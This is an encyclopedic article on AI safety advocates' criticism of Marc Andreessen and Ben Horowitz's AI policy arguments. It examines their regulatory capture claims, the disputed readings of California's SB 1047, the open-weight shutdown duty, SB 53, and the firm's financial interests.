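# Criticism of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's AI policy arguments by AI safety advocates

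## What Andreessen and Horowitz argue, and who answered them

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are American technology investors who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009. Since 2023 they have argued, in essays and on their podcast, that most proposals to regulate artificial intelligence would entrench the largest technology companies, crush startups and help China. The dispute peaked in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. The bill's supporters, along with researchers and writers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, replied that the firm misdescribed the bill, had money at stake, and drew the wrong conclusions about big companies and China.

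Shin (2023), in Fortune, credits Andreessen with creating Mosaic, the first widely used web browser. He later co-founded the browser company Netscape, where Horowitz worked, and the two then started the software company Loudcloud. In a 2025 interview at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford, the host said that their firm's funds exceeded $40 billion and that Andreessen had been spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago since the November 2024 election, advising Donald Trump.

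### The podcast and the Little Tech Agenda

On its *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast* page, a16z says the founders' show covers "everything from policy to business to culture." About thirty episodes came out between August 2023 and November 2025, and most have little to do with AI regulation. Topics include Hollywood, the crisis in higher education, crime in Las Vegas and building a startup. Three episodes from 2024 bear most directly on the dispute.

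Horowitz announced in *Politics and the Future* (December 2023) that the firm would support political candidates for the first time. He wrote that good regulation can let an industry thrive while protecting consumers, as internet rules did in the 1990s, and that bad regulation can kill an industry, as it did with nuclear power. In *Politics & the Future of Tech*, an episode released on April 2, 2024, he and Andreessen discussed why the political interests of "Big Tech" often conflict with a good technological future, and why the country needs decentralized AI.

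Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published the fullest joint statement of their politics, *The Little Tech Agenda*, on July 5, 2024. They use "Little Tech" to mean technology startups, as opposed to the established giants. They call bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promise to support or oppose politicians solely on their policies toward startups, regardless of party. Beyond AI, they object to the treatment of blockchain companies, pressure on banks to drop disfavored startups, limits on the sale of startups to big companies, and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, the rise in value of assets the owner has not sold. Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at a16z, later described the agenda's aim more briefly on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He said the aim is a level playing field on which small companies can compete, with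 no handouts or special favors.

Eleven days after publishing the agenda, the founders discussed it on their show in *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024) and endorsed Trump for president. Fortune reported the next day that AI was one of their three main reasons, along with taxes and cryptocurrency, but Andreessen named the tax on unrealized gains as his "final straw." Going by the topic list that The Ben & Marc Show (2024) posted with the video, AI and its regulation took up about twenty of the ninety minutes.

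The third episode, *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks* (2024), appeared on November 5, election day. Four days earlier, Horowitz and Andreessen had signed a joint statement, *AI for Startups* (2024), with Microsoft leaders Satya Nadella and Brad Smith. The episode notes are milder in tone than the July broadcast. In them, The Ben & Marc Show called for informed debate on AI's risks and benefits and for "common ground," and also pointed to conflicts within the AI safety community over censorship.

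In November 2025 Andreessen and Horowitz talked with David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, about what a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) page describes as certain AI companies' "regulatory capture playbook". In July 2026, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) addressed the growing push to restrict open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Horowitz defended these models as critical for security, innovation and competition.

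### Regulatory capture, and Baptists and bootleggers

The founders' case rests on two borrowed ideas. One is regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Andreessen and Horowitz argue that a dominant company starts out as a startup and fights its way up, but once it has power it tries to "pull the rope ladder up behind" it, using politics to obtain "a wall of laws and regulations" that newcomers cannot climb. They say the result is a monopoly or cartel enforced by the government, followed by stagnation. They take the soaring prices of education, health care and housing as signs that this has already happened in those industries.

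The other idea explains how such rules win public support. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 for coalitions in which sincere reformers give cover to people who profit from a rule. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, illustrates it with the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s. Devout Christians wanted the ban because they believed drink was destroying the country's morals. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted it because it removed their lawful competitors, and the two groups didn't need to conspire.

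Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers are cynical. His modern example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a banking reform passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail," but he writes that the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. In the AI debate, he sees the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that the technology threatens human existence, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would earn more if regulation left a small group of government-approved AI suppliers, protected from startups and open-source competitors.

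Andreessen then blurs his distinction between the two groups by writing that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger." He counts universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets among the funders. He also grants that questioning motives does not settle the matter and that both groups' arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

### The argument step by step

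Andreessen and Horowitz's case has four premises and a conclusion, though neither founder has set it out as a single chain of reasoning. The parts come from Andreessen's solo essay, the agenda they wrote together, and the podcast.

1. **Catastrophic risk from AI is speculative.** This is Andreessen's claim in the 2023 essay. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error," because AI is mathematics and computer code that people build, own and control. Animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to do so; a program has no such history and therefore, he argues, no goals of its own. He also objects to the form of the warnings. Those who issue them, he says, offer no testable hypothesis, cannot say what would prove them wrong, and fall back on the point that nobody can rule catastrophe out. He likens their movement to an apocalyptic cult. Of the five dangers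 he considers, he dismisses four: extinction, social ruin, mass unemployment and crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm.

2. **Rules on the development of models fall hardest on startups.** The general form is in the Little Tech Agenda: an established company already has the brand, the customers and the money, so each new legal burden widens its lead. The July 2024 episode applied this to a federal measure, President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The founders objected that the order would regulate the use of computing power on a scale that only firms such as Microsoft and Google possessed, and so hand control of the field to a few of them. Andreessen predicted "an OPEC of AI," after the cartel of oil-exporting countries, and wondered aloud whether the administration was acting from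 ignorance or malevolence.

3. **Large companies therefore welcome such rules.** Here the bootleggers come in. The 2023 essay has AI chief executives seeking regulatory barriers for profit, and the Little Tech Agenda generalizes the charge to incumbents in "market after market." The April 2024 episode took up the same conflict between the interests of Big Tech and those of everyone else. The founders do not want to hold the big companies back, however. Andreessen's essay would let them build as fast and aggressively as they can, so long as they get no protection from competitors.

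4. **Slowing American developers helps China.** Andreessen's essay calls Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI." The Chinese Communist Party, he writes, sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and means to spread that model abroad through telecommunications networks, foreign loans and consumer apps. The Little Tech Agenda supplies an economic link. Technology drives the American economy and pays for the military, and startups are the vanguard of technology, so a policy that hurts startups weakens the country as a whole. On the July episode Andreessen praised Trump for understanding that the United States must win the AI race. Horowitz offered Europe as the warning, a continent that had in his view "eliminated almost all innovation" by trying to prevent harms in advance.

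5. **So the law should punish harmful uses and leave development free.** Hacking, bank theft, terrorism and the making of biological weapons are already crimes, Andreessen points out in the essay, and he knows of no proposed misuse of AI that is legal today. If someone finds one, the legislature can ban that use. Governments should meanwhile put AI to work in defense, for instance against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers at all.

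The founders gave another argument for this conclusion in the July episode. According to Fortune, they said they had told Biden's officials that regulating the technology, rather than its applications, could end up banning some kinds of higher mathematics. Andreessen said the officials replied, in what he presented as a verbatim quotation, that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He said he could not tolerate the prospect of linear algebra, a standard part of university mathematics, becoming a state secret.

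### SB 1047

These general claims became a fight over a specific bill, California's Senate Bill 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. According to his office's press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the bill aimed to protect the public from the use of AI to attack critical infrastructure, develop chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, or commit automated crime. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Three organizations sponsored it, which in California means that they backed it from outside the legislature: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, 2024. Two weeks later, in *California's Senate Bill 1047*, Midha and Harris (2024) reported the vote to a16z's podcast audience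 and urged listeners to read the bill and spread the word. The Assembly passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In 2025 Newsom signed a later AI bill of Wiener's, SB 53, which Wiener discussed on another podcast from Lawfare.

### The critics

Wiener was the most prominent of those who answered the firm, and his positions made it harder to portray the bill as hostile to technology. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, notes that Wiener describes himself as in favor of AI, innovation and open source, and that critics on the left have faulted him for being too cozy with the industry. After the veto, Wiener complained that companies building extremely powerful technology still faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

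Staff of the bill's sponsors also argued for it in public. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risks. In the interview *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*, he called the bill "pretty modest" and suggested that some opponents mainly feared it as a first step toward shutting down AI development. Sunny Gandhi handled political affairs at Encode Justice, a youth organization, and Teri Olle directed Economic Security California Action. Olle, Senator Scott Wiener and Encode Justice's founder, Sneha Revanur, all told Lovely that they were far more concerned about catastrophes short of human extinction than about extinction itself. The bill also had scientific backers, above all Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom Wiener's office called the two most cited AI researchers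 of all time.

Garrison Lovely's August 2024 article in The Nation, published before the Assembly voted on the bill, was one of the sharpest attacks on a16z by a journalist. He called the firm's opposition the most coordinated and intense that the bill faced, and criticized its open letters and the articles its founders and partners had placed in newspapers and magazines. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, also disputed the firm's account of the bill.

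Three independent writers with large followings joined the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz publishes a long weekly digest of AI news and commentary. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast on AI and history, joined earlier than most, with a reply to Andreessen's 2023 essay.

Some of the founders' critics were not part of the AI safety movement. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, answered the agenda within a week, before the episode about it had aired, in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024). He began with the firm's political donations. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar, annotated Andreessen's essay with objections. One was that Andreessen resorted to name-calling instead of answering whether AI will kill everyone, though Jacobs himself sees no plausible scenario in which it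 does.

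## The disputed claims about what SB 1047 required

Legislators amended SB 1047 several times during the debate, so judging a claim requires checking the version that was current when it was made. Some of a16z's claims were false according to the bill's text. Others were legal interpretations that a court might have accepted, and a few were predictions about how companies would behave, which were never tested because the governor vetoed the bill. The bill's defenders also made errors, mostly by overlooking what an earlier version had said.

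Four versions of the bill matter to these disputes. The Senate passed the bill in May 2024, and amendments on June 5 narrowed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis dated June 18, set out a further redraft, and the law firm Foley (2024) dates the resulting amendments to July 3. The last large changes came in August, shortly before the final votes.

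Two letters contain most of the legal argument. Wiener (2024) sent the first, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, to a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator on July 1. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, signed the firm's August 2 reply (a16z, 2024). The reply addressed the July 3 text of the bill, which was not yet in print when Wiener wrote, although he already described some of its provisions.

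### Proving that a model "can't possibly" do harm

Midha (2024), a general partner at a16z, told the firm's audience in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the hazardous capabilities listed in the bill. The interview is an edited version of the podcast Midha and Harris released on June 6.

The claim was false when the podcast came out. The June 5 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." A developer also did not have to show that its model was harmless. If the model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the developer could still comply by giving reasonable assurance that its safeguards would prevent an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.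 Two months later, a16z quoted the same definition in a letter, while making the arguable complaint that the bill offered no other guidance on what the phrase meant.

*Lies and deception*, an article Lovely wrote with a co-author, used Midha's version as one of its two main pieces of evidence that the firm's campaign was dishonest. It answered that the bill "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance, which is not quite right either. Until June 5, a developer seeking exemption from most of the duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. That phrase is stricter than "reasonable assurance" but still much weaker than "can't possibly." The bill's text can show that a statement was false but not what the speaker knew, so it can't settle the article's charge that a16z lied.

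The California Chamber of Commerce had a better objection to the same provision. A developer had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could learn its capabilities only by training and testing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption.

### Criminal liability

Y Combinator falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Under the bill, they could face criminal charges only for perjury, because a senior officer had to certify compliance under oath. As Wiener pointed out, perjury means knowingly making a false statement. A wrong prediction about a model isn't perjury, even if the model later causes harm.

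a16z's wording was different. In the June interview with Midha, the firm's interviewer said that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers." That was true as far as it went, and the introduction to the published interview correctly tied jail to misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state. Midha's answer went further. He spoke of criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad" and said that no rational founder would risk jail time to advance the field, which repeats Y Combinator's mistake. On a Lawfare podcast, Wiener complained that some people within a16z kept telling developers the bill would send them to prison.

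The two letters quote the firm's sentence differently. Wiener's letter uses "model developers," as in the published interview, while a16z quotes itself as warning of liability for "startups and their founders." Wiener's complaint that the sentence misled people into thinking startups were covered fits the firm's version better than the wording he quoted.

The firm's legal argument about perjury is stronger than the slogans. Under the July text, the officer had to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and to the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them, both of which are judgments about an uncertain future. In its letter, a16z argued that California's standard for perjury is willfulness, meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts, and that officers would hesitate to sign. It overreached in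 saying that an officer might face prosecution for leaving out a dire consequence "regardless of likelihood," because by its own account of the law, the officer would have to know the statement was false. a16z also predicted that lawyers would pad each certification with every conceivable risk until it gave the state very little information. That is plausible, and the letter cites research on financial reporting in which, past a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

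### Whether the bill covered startups

Whether SB 1047 applied depended on the model, and the bill had no exemption for startups as such. From June 5, a newly trained model counted as a covered model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) and that much computing would cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this change a severe weakening. The earlier text had also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024, however little computing it used.

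To see how the two tests interact, suppose one AI chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

- Training with 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs about $139 million. The model is covered.
- If the rental price halves, the same run costs about $69 million, and the model is no longer covered.
- The two tests coincide at $1.44 an hour. Below that price, a developer has to use more than 10^26 FLOP before the bill applies.

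Falling prices therefore narrowed the bill's coverage of new models. Midha argued the opposite, that models using far less computing would soon match the largest existing ones and that the threshold "would quickly expand" to cover them. This was a fair criticism of the text before June 5, but it was false of the version current when the podcast came out, because a model below 10^26 FLOP stayed outside the bill no matter how capable it was. Midha also asked whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries and data purchases, and called these open questions. The amended definition answered both by counting only the cost of computing power.

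In its August letter, a16z compared the threshold to export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. Those controls limited a machine's speed, whereas SB 1047 counted the total operations in a training run. The letter puts the iPhone 14 at 15.8 trillion operations a second, a speed at which it would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

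The letter's evidence that startups already crossed the threshold is also weak. It says that training costs at early-stage AI companies "routinely exceed" $100 million because many have raised more than that from investors. But that money also pays for other models, failed experiments, staff and serving customers, while the bill's threshold was based on what the computing for one model would cost.

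The firm had a much stronger point about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Under the July text, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP created a new covered model, regardless of cost. On the assumptions above, such a run costs about $42 million. If computing prices halved, it would cost about $21 million and still be covered, so in this case cheaper computing would have brought smaller companies under the bill. Wiener wrote more than once that only models costing over $100 million were covered, although elsewhere in the same letter he mentioned fine-tuning with "massive amounts of compute."

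a16z then spoiled the point by saying that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. Those figures are for training whole models from scratch. The fine-tuning clause counted only computing that someone added to a model already covered, and the law firm Orrick (2024) had reported on July 19 that no publicly disclosed model was large enough to be covered in the first place.

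The same figures do support a more modest forecast, that more models would soon have come under the bill, starting with those of the largest developers. If the computing used to train leading models grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, as the letter says, a developer training with 3×10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 within about ten months.

The letter also correctly says that the bill set no minimum for some "covered model derivatives," a term that included even unmodified copies. But it wrongly concludes from this that anyone who modifies a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law." The duties fell on a "developer," a term the July text limited to those who first trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. A startup that downloaded a covered model and built a product on it had no safety duties under the bill, although it could lose the model if a court ordered the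 developer to shut it down.

Finally, the letter objects that a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could change the thresholds from 2027 with "no requirements or guardrails." Under the redraft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published, the agency had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards and could not change the $100 million figure. It could, however, lower the fine-tuning threshold, which had no minimum dollar amount.

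### New civil liability

Wiener denied that the bill created significant new liability. He wrote that anyone harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer under tort law, whereas SB 1047 let only the state's attorney general sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

a16z had the stronger argument on this claim. The bill added new duties and penalties to existing law. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30 percent after that. In the example above, those fines would be about $14 million and $42 million, counting only the cost of computing. The attorney general could also seek an order to shut down or delete a model. Under the July text, an imminent threat to public safety was enough for such an order, even if no catastrophe had occurred. An August amendment limited most fines to violations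 that cause harm or an imminent risk, and Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented this as a narrowing of the bill. Wiener's July description was therefore closer to the amended text than to the one under debate at the time.

The firm's account of existing law is less convincing. a16z wrote that developers face little tort liability today because contracts with users bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss." SB 1047 covered mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million from cyberattacks or autonomous crime. Most victims would have no contract with the developer, and many would suffer injuries, not just financial losses.

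### The shutdown duty and open-weight models

Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it. Opponents called this a kill switch and said it would end the release of open-weight models, because a company cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher whose company a16z had backed, wrote that the requirement would devastate the open-source community.

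Wiener replied that he believed the bill had never required developers to keep control over modified versions no longer in their possession, and Lovely repeated this. But before June 5, the bill's definition of a shutdown covered copies held by any "person." The amended text limited it to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. Critics therefore had a fair basis for reading the spring version as a threat to open releases.

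The July redraft created a new ambiguity. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model," or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer." a16z noticed that the words about control applied only to derivatives, and concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down every covered model, wherever it was. That reading of the clause is arguable, but it conflicts with the definition of a derivative, which included unmodified copies. Weights downloaded by someone else are an unmodified copy, so the developer would have had to shut them down only if it controlled them. The committee also stated that it meant to exclude versions outside the developer's control.

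The letter also raised the concern that hackers could exploit a shutdown switch inside the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said a developer could avoid this by building the shutdown into the hardware that runs the model instead of the model itself.

The greater difficulty for open weights was that the original developer also had to give reasonable assurance about derivatives, including versions that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 FLOP. The committee doubted that this was possible. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of that amount, begins to change a model's behavior. A company releasing open weights would therefore have had to vouch for a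 model that strangers could alter very cheaply. That companies would have stopped releasing such models is a forecast, but this duty was a better reason to fear it than the kill switch.

### Leaving California

Midha predicted that most startups would move to friendlier states or countries. Wiener answered that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, as the state's data privacy law does.

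a16z replied that the bill contained no such rule, and the definitions bear this out: a developer was a person who trained a covered model, with no mention of place. The letter argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a company could escape by leaving. It also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states. Lawyers often plead in the alternative like this, but the two points pull against each other, since a law that companies can avoid by moving puts less of a burden on business elsewhere. Foley described the bill as covering those who train or provide covered models in California, which would catch a Texas company with Californian customers. The question was a genuinely legal one, and only a court could have settled it.

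Whether companies would have left California can only be predicted, and each side chose its own evidence. Wiener said that San Francisco had come "roaring back" after people declared Miami and Austin the new centers of technology. The firm answered with employment data showing that San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and noted that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas. It also pointed out that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from the European Union because of its rules. That example supports Wiener's legal point, because the rules affected both companies even though they are American. But it also suggests that Californians might have had to wait for new models or go without them.

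### What the August amendments changed

The amendments Calvin summarized on August 15 met many of the objections in a16z's letter. The text the California Legislature passed two weeks later compares with the July version as follows.

| Objection | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Officers risk prosecution | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
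| Fine-tuning could make a startup a "developer" | 3×10^25 FLOP, at any cost | 3×10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million |
| "Reasonable assurance" is vague | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law |
| The shutdown duty covers released models | "A covered model" | "A covered model controlled by a developer" |
| Developers answer for other people's misuse | Harm "caused or enabled" by the model | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by it |
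| Competitors could request safety reports as public records | No exemption | Exempt, though developers publish redacted copies |

No agency could lower the new $10 million floor, and the bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division, instead giving its main tasks to an existing agency. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide by the bill's supporters, specified that the shutdown duty did not cover copies of open-weight models held by other people. Other objections remained because the bill still regulated the development of models and did not mention California in its definition of a developer. Outside audits, which the June redraft had put off until 2028, would now begin in 2026.

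Some criticism described an outdated version of the bill. Lovely faults several members of Congress for writing that the bill forced companies to follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The June 5 text did require developers to "implement all covered guidance," including NIST's, but the July redraft required them only to consider it.

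### Critics whom supporters respected, and SB 53

Supporters considered some of the opposition honest. Lovely names Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as critics who argued in good faith. Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research institute, debated the bill with Calvin on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. The host said that the guests' views had evolved along with the bill's text, and he thought the weakened version was probably better overall. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made an argument similar to a16z's but did not talk about jail. It argued that the bill would entrench companies that already had large models, because it treated models built on existing ones more leniently than new ones.

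Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, addressed the startup objection more directly. The law, which Newsom signed in 2025, reserves its fullest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A startup that spent heavily on training one very large model would have fallen under SB 1047, but it avoids SB 53's fullest duties until its revenue passes that threshold. The penalties are also lighter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let developers give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used only internally, instead of making those assessments public. The AI developer Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

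SB 53 has a revenue threshold, but it still places duties on companies for developing models, which a16z opposes in principle. Midha had asked for "zero liability at the model layer," whatever the size of the developer.

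## Regulatory capture and the firm's own financial interests

Andreessen and Horowitz opposed SB 1047 partly because they think even a well-drafted safety law ends up protecting the largest AI companies, which can best afford to comply. The bill's supporters answered that most of the large companies had opposed the bill, and that a16z had a large financial stake in AI policy.

### How a safety rule could help a large company

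The capture argument starts from the fact that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs lawyers, auditors, written safety plans and staff to deal with regulators whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose these cost $2 million a year. A startup with annual revenue of $10 million would spend a fifth of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02 percent. If the rules also drive away competitors, and their absence is worth more than $2 million a year to the large company, it profits from the rules and has a reason to lobby for them. In Andreessen's account, safety advocates are the "Baptists" who supply the public justification.

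SB 1047 in effect exempted small developers because it covered only models that were very expensive to train. In this example, the startup would pay nothing and its large rival would pay $2 million. The exemption would not remove the concern entirely, because a startup would face the full cost just as it grew large enough to challenge the leaders, and a later legislature could lower the threshold.

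### Which companies wanted SB 1047

If large companies seek safety rules for profit, they should have supported this bill, but most did not. Scott Alexander, who told the supporters' side on Astral Codex Ten using anonymous sources, wrote that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Elon Musk's company xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after legislators adopted its suggestions. Alexander thought the three companies' opposition proved the capture charge "exactly wrong," and he complained that no opponent seemed to have changed their mind because of it.

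The lineup is strong evidence against the claim that SB 1047 was a big-company project, but Alexander overstates what it proves. A coalition of Baptists and bootleggers needs only a few bootleggers, and two leading developers did back the bill. A law can also entrench companies that lobbied against it, and a company that fights a state law may still welcome a federal one. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Bari Weiss in an interview after the 2024 election that he and other large AI companies had supported regulation. He wanted safety rules that would "only affect OpenAI and a small handful of others," and said that rules putting smaller efforts at a disadvantage would be a real mistake.

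Andreessen faults people who warn of AI catastrophe for offering no testable hypothesis. The regulatory capture argument is testable. It implies that the biggest AI companies would support regulation, but three of them opposed SB 1047.

### The charge against Anthropic

By November 2025 the founders and their guest David Sacks were directing the charge of regulatory capture mainly at Anthropic. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), one of the hosts complained that companies with early leads wanted to "cut off all new companies from developing AI," and Sacks named Anthropic. Its co-founder Jack Clark had given a speech comparing fear of AI to a child's fear of monsters in the dark, except that with AI the monsters are there when the lights go on. Sacks said that a lawyer in the audience later reported Clark's answers to questions, which Sacks called a "smoking gun."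 By that account, Clark admitted that California's SB 53 was a stepping stone to a system in which Washington approves models before release, and that frightening people was part of the strategy.

His argument about approval systems is stronger than his evidence about Anthropic. He said agencies set up approvals for good reasons, but the reasons soon stop mattering, and success comes to depend on "how good your government affairs team is." That favors large companies over two founders in a garage, who have no such team. Delay also does more damage in a fast-moving field. Sacks said some export license requests for chips had waited two years, while AI companies release new models every three or four months. These are serious objections to licensing, but they apply much less to SB 53, which is mainly about disclosure and places its most extensive requirements only on companies as large as Anthropic.

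Sacks acknowledged that Anthropic denied the charge. His account of Clark's answers is also secondhand. Even if it is accurate, it shows that Anthropic wants stricter rules later and thinks public alarm would help get them, and a company that sincerely feared AI might want the same.

One of the hosts argued that Anthropic can't believe its own warnings, since it buys chips faster than anyone and, he said, has the worst security in the industry. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz summarized Anthropic's stated reason for building what it fears as a plan to stay at the frontier, work out how to do so safely, earn enough to continue, and alert the government. Anthropic could therefore be sincere in its warnings even if critics consider the plan reckless.

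Elsewhere in the same conversation, the speakers treated requests for cryptocurrency regulation differently. Sacks said that crypto companies mostly wanted clear rules, and a host agreed that "everybody just wanted rules." Horowitz has called a16z the largest blockchain investor in the world. The two industries differ, since Sacks says regulators were prosecuting crypto companies without telling them what the law required. Still, if a16z can sincerely ask for rules in an industry where it has invested heavily, a request for rules can't be proof of capture in AI.

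### What Biden's officials are supposed to have said

The founders also say, based on their own meetings, that the government itself planned a cartel. They met senior White House staff in Washington in May 2024, and Andreessen told Weiss about the meetings that December. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* reports that he called them "absolutely horrifying" and said officials told the founders flatly not to fund AI startups. He later told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, as quoted by the news site Mind Matters, that the officials said AI would be "a function of two or three large companies" under direct government control. "There will be no start-ups," he recalled them saying. In the 2025 conversation, Andreessen added that the officials had "explicitly" said they would ban open source. The speakers also said that the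 official who talked of restricting mathematics now worked at Anthropic, along with "all the top Biden AI employees."

Altman rejected the story, telling Weiss, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." He said that he and other companies had met the administration, but that nobody had ever proposed letting only a few companies build AI. His denial deserves some weight, because OpenAI would almost certainly have been one of those companies. But he also had a reason to deny such a plan, and he was describing his own meetings, not the founders'. TechCrunch said it did not know whom Andreessen had met or how they would remember the conversation.

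Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, described the administration's aims differently in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. He said the administration was building a foundation for its successors. Klein, who raised Andreessen's criticism with him, said the policy had done very little to hold the technology back and that "everything is voluntary." This slightly understates the requirements, since Biden's 2023 order obliged developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but requiring reports is far from creating a cartel. The administration's telecommunications agency also recommended in July 2024 against restricting open-weight models for the time being. The best public evidence for Andreessen's view is a rule Sacks cited from the administration's last week, which required licenses, with exceptions, for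 sales of advanced chips around the world. It would have given Washington great power over computing hardware, though it did not limit how many American companies could build models.

Horowitz's earliest description of the White House's thinking suggests a way to reconcile the accounts. On the July 2024 episode, two months after the meetings, he mocked officials for being sure that startups would not matter and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models." That is a forecast about the cost of AI. If officials made it and added that they meant to regulate those few companies closely, two startup investors could have thought they were choosing the winners. Andreessen's later versions are inconsistent with this reading. Without a transcript, an outsider can't tell which is closer to what the officials said.

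In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz made a related accusation that large AI companies were shaping Biden's policy "from the inside" through staff on loan to agencies from outside organizations. The Washington Examiner reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that Buchanan had ties to a think tank, CSET, while in government, but cautioned that this did not mean the think tank or its donors dictated his opinions. The same caution applies to officials who later took jobs at Anthropic.

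### Federal control in June 2026

Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump partly to keep the government out of AI development. Relations between his administration and Anthropic were already bad when, on February 27, 2026, he directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, quotes the order at length. In June the administration went further and placed an export-control order on Fable, Anthropic's flagship model.

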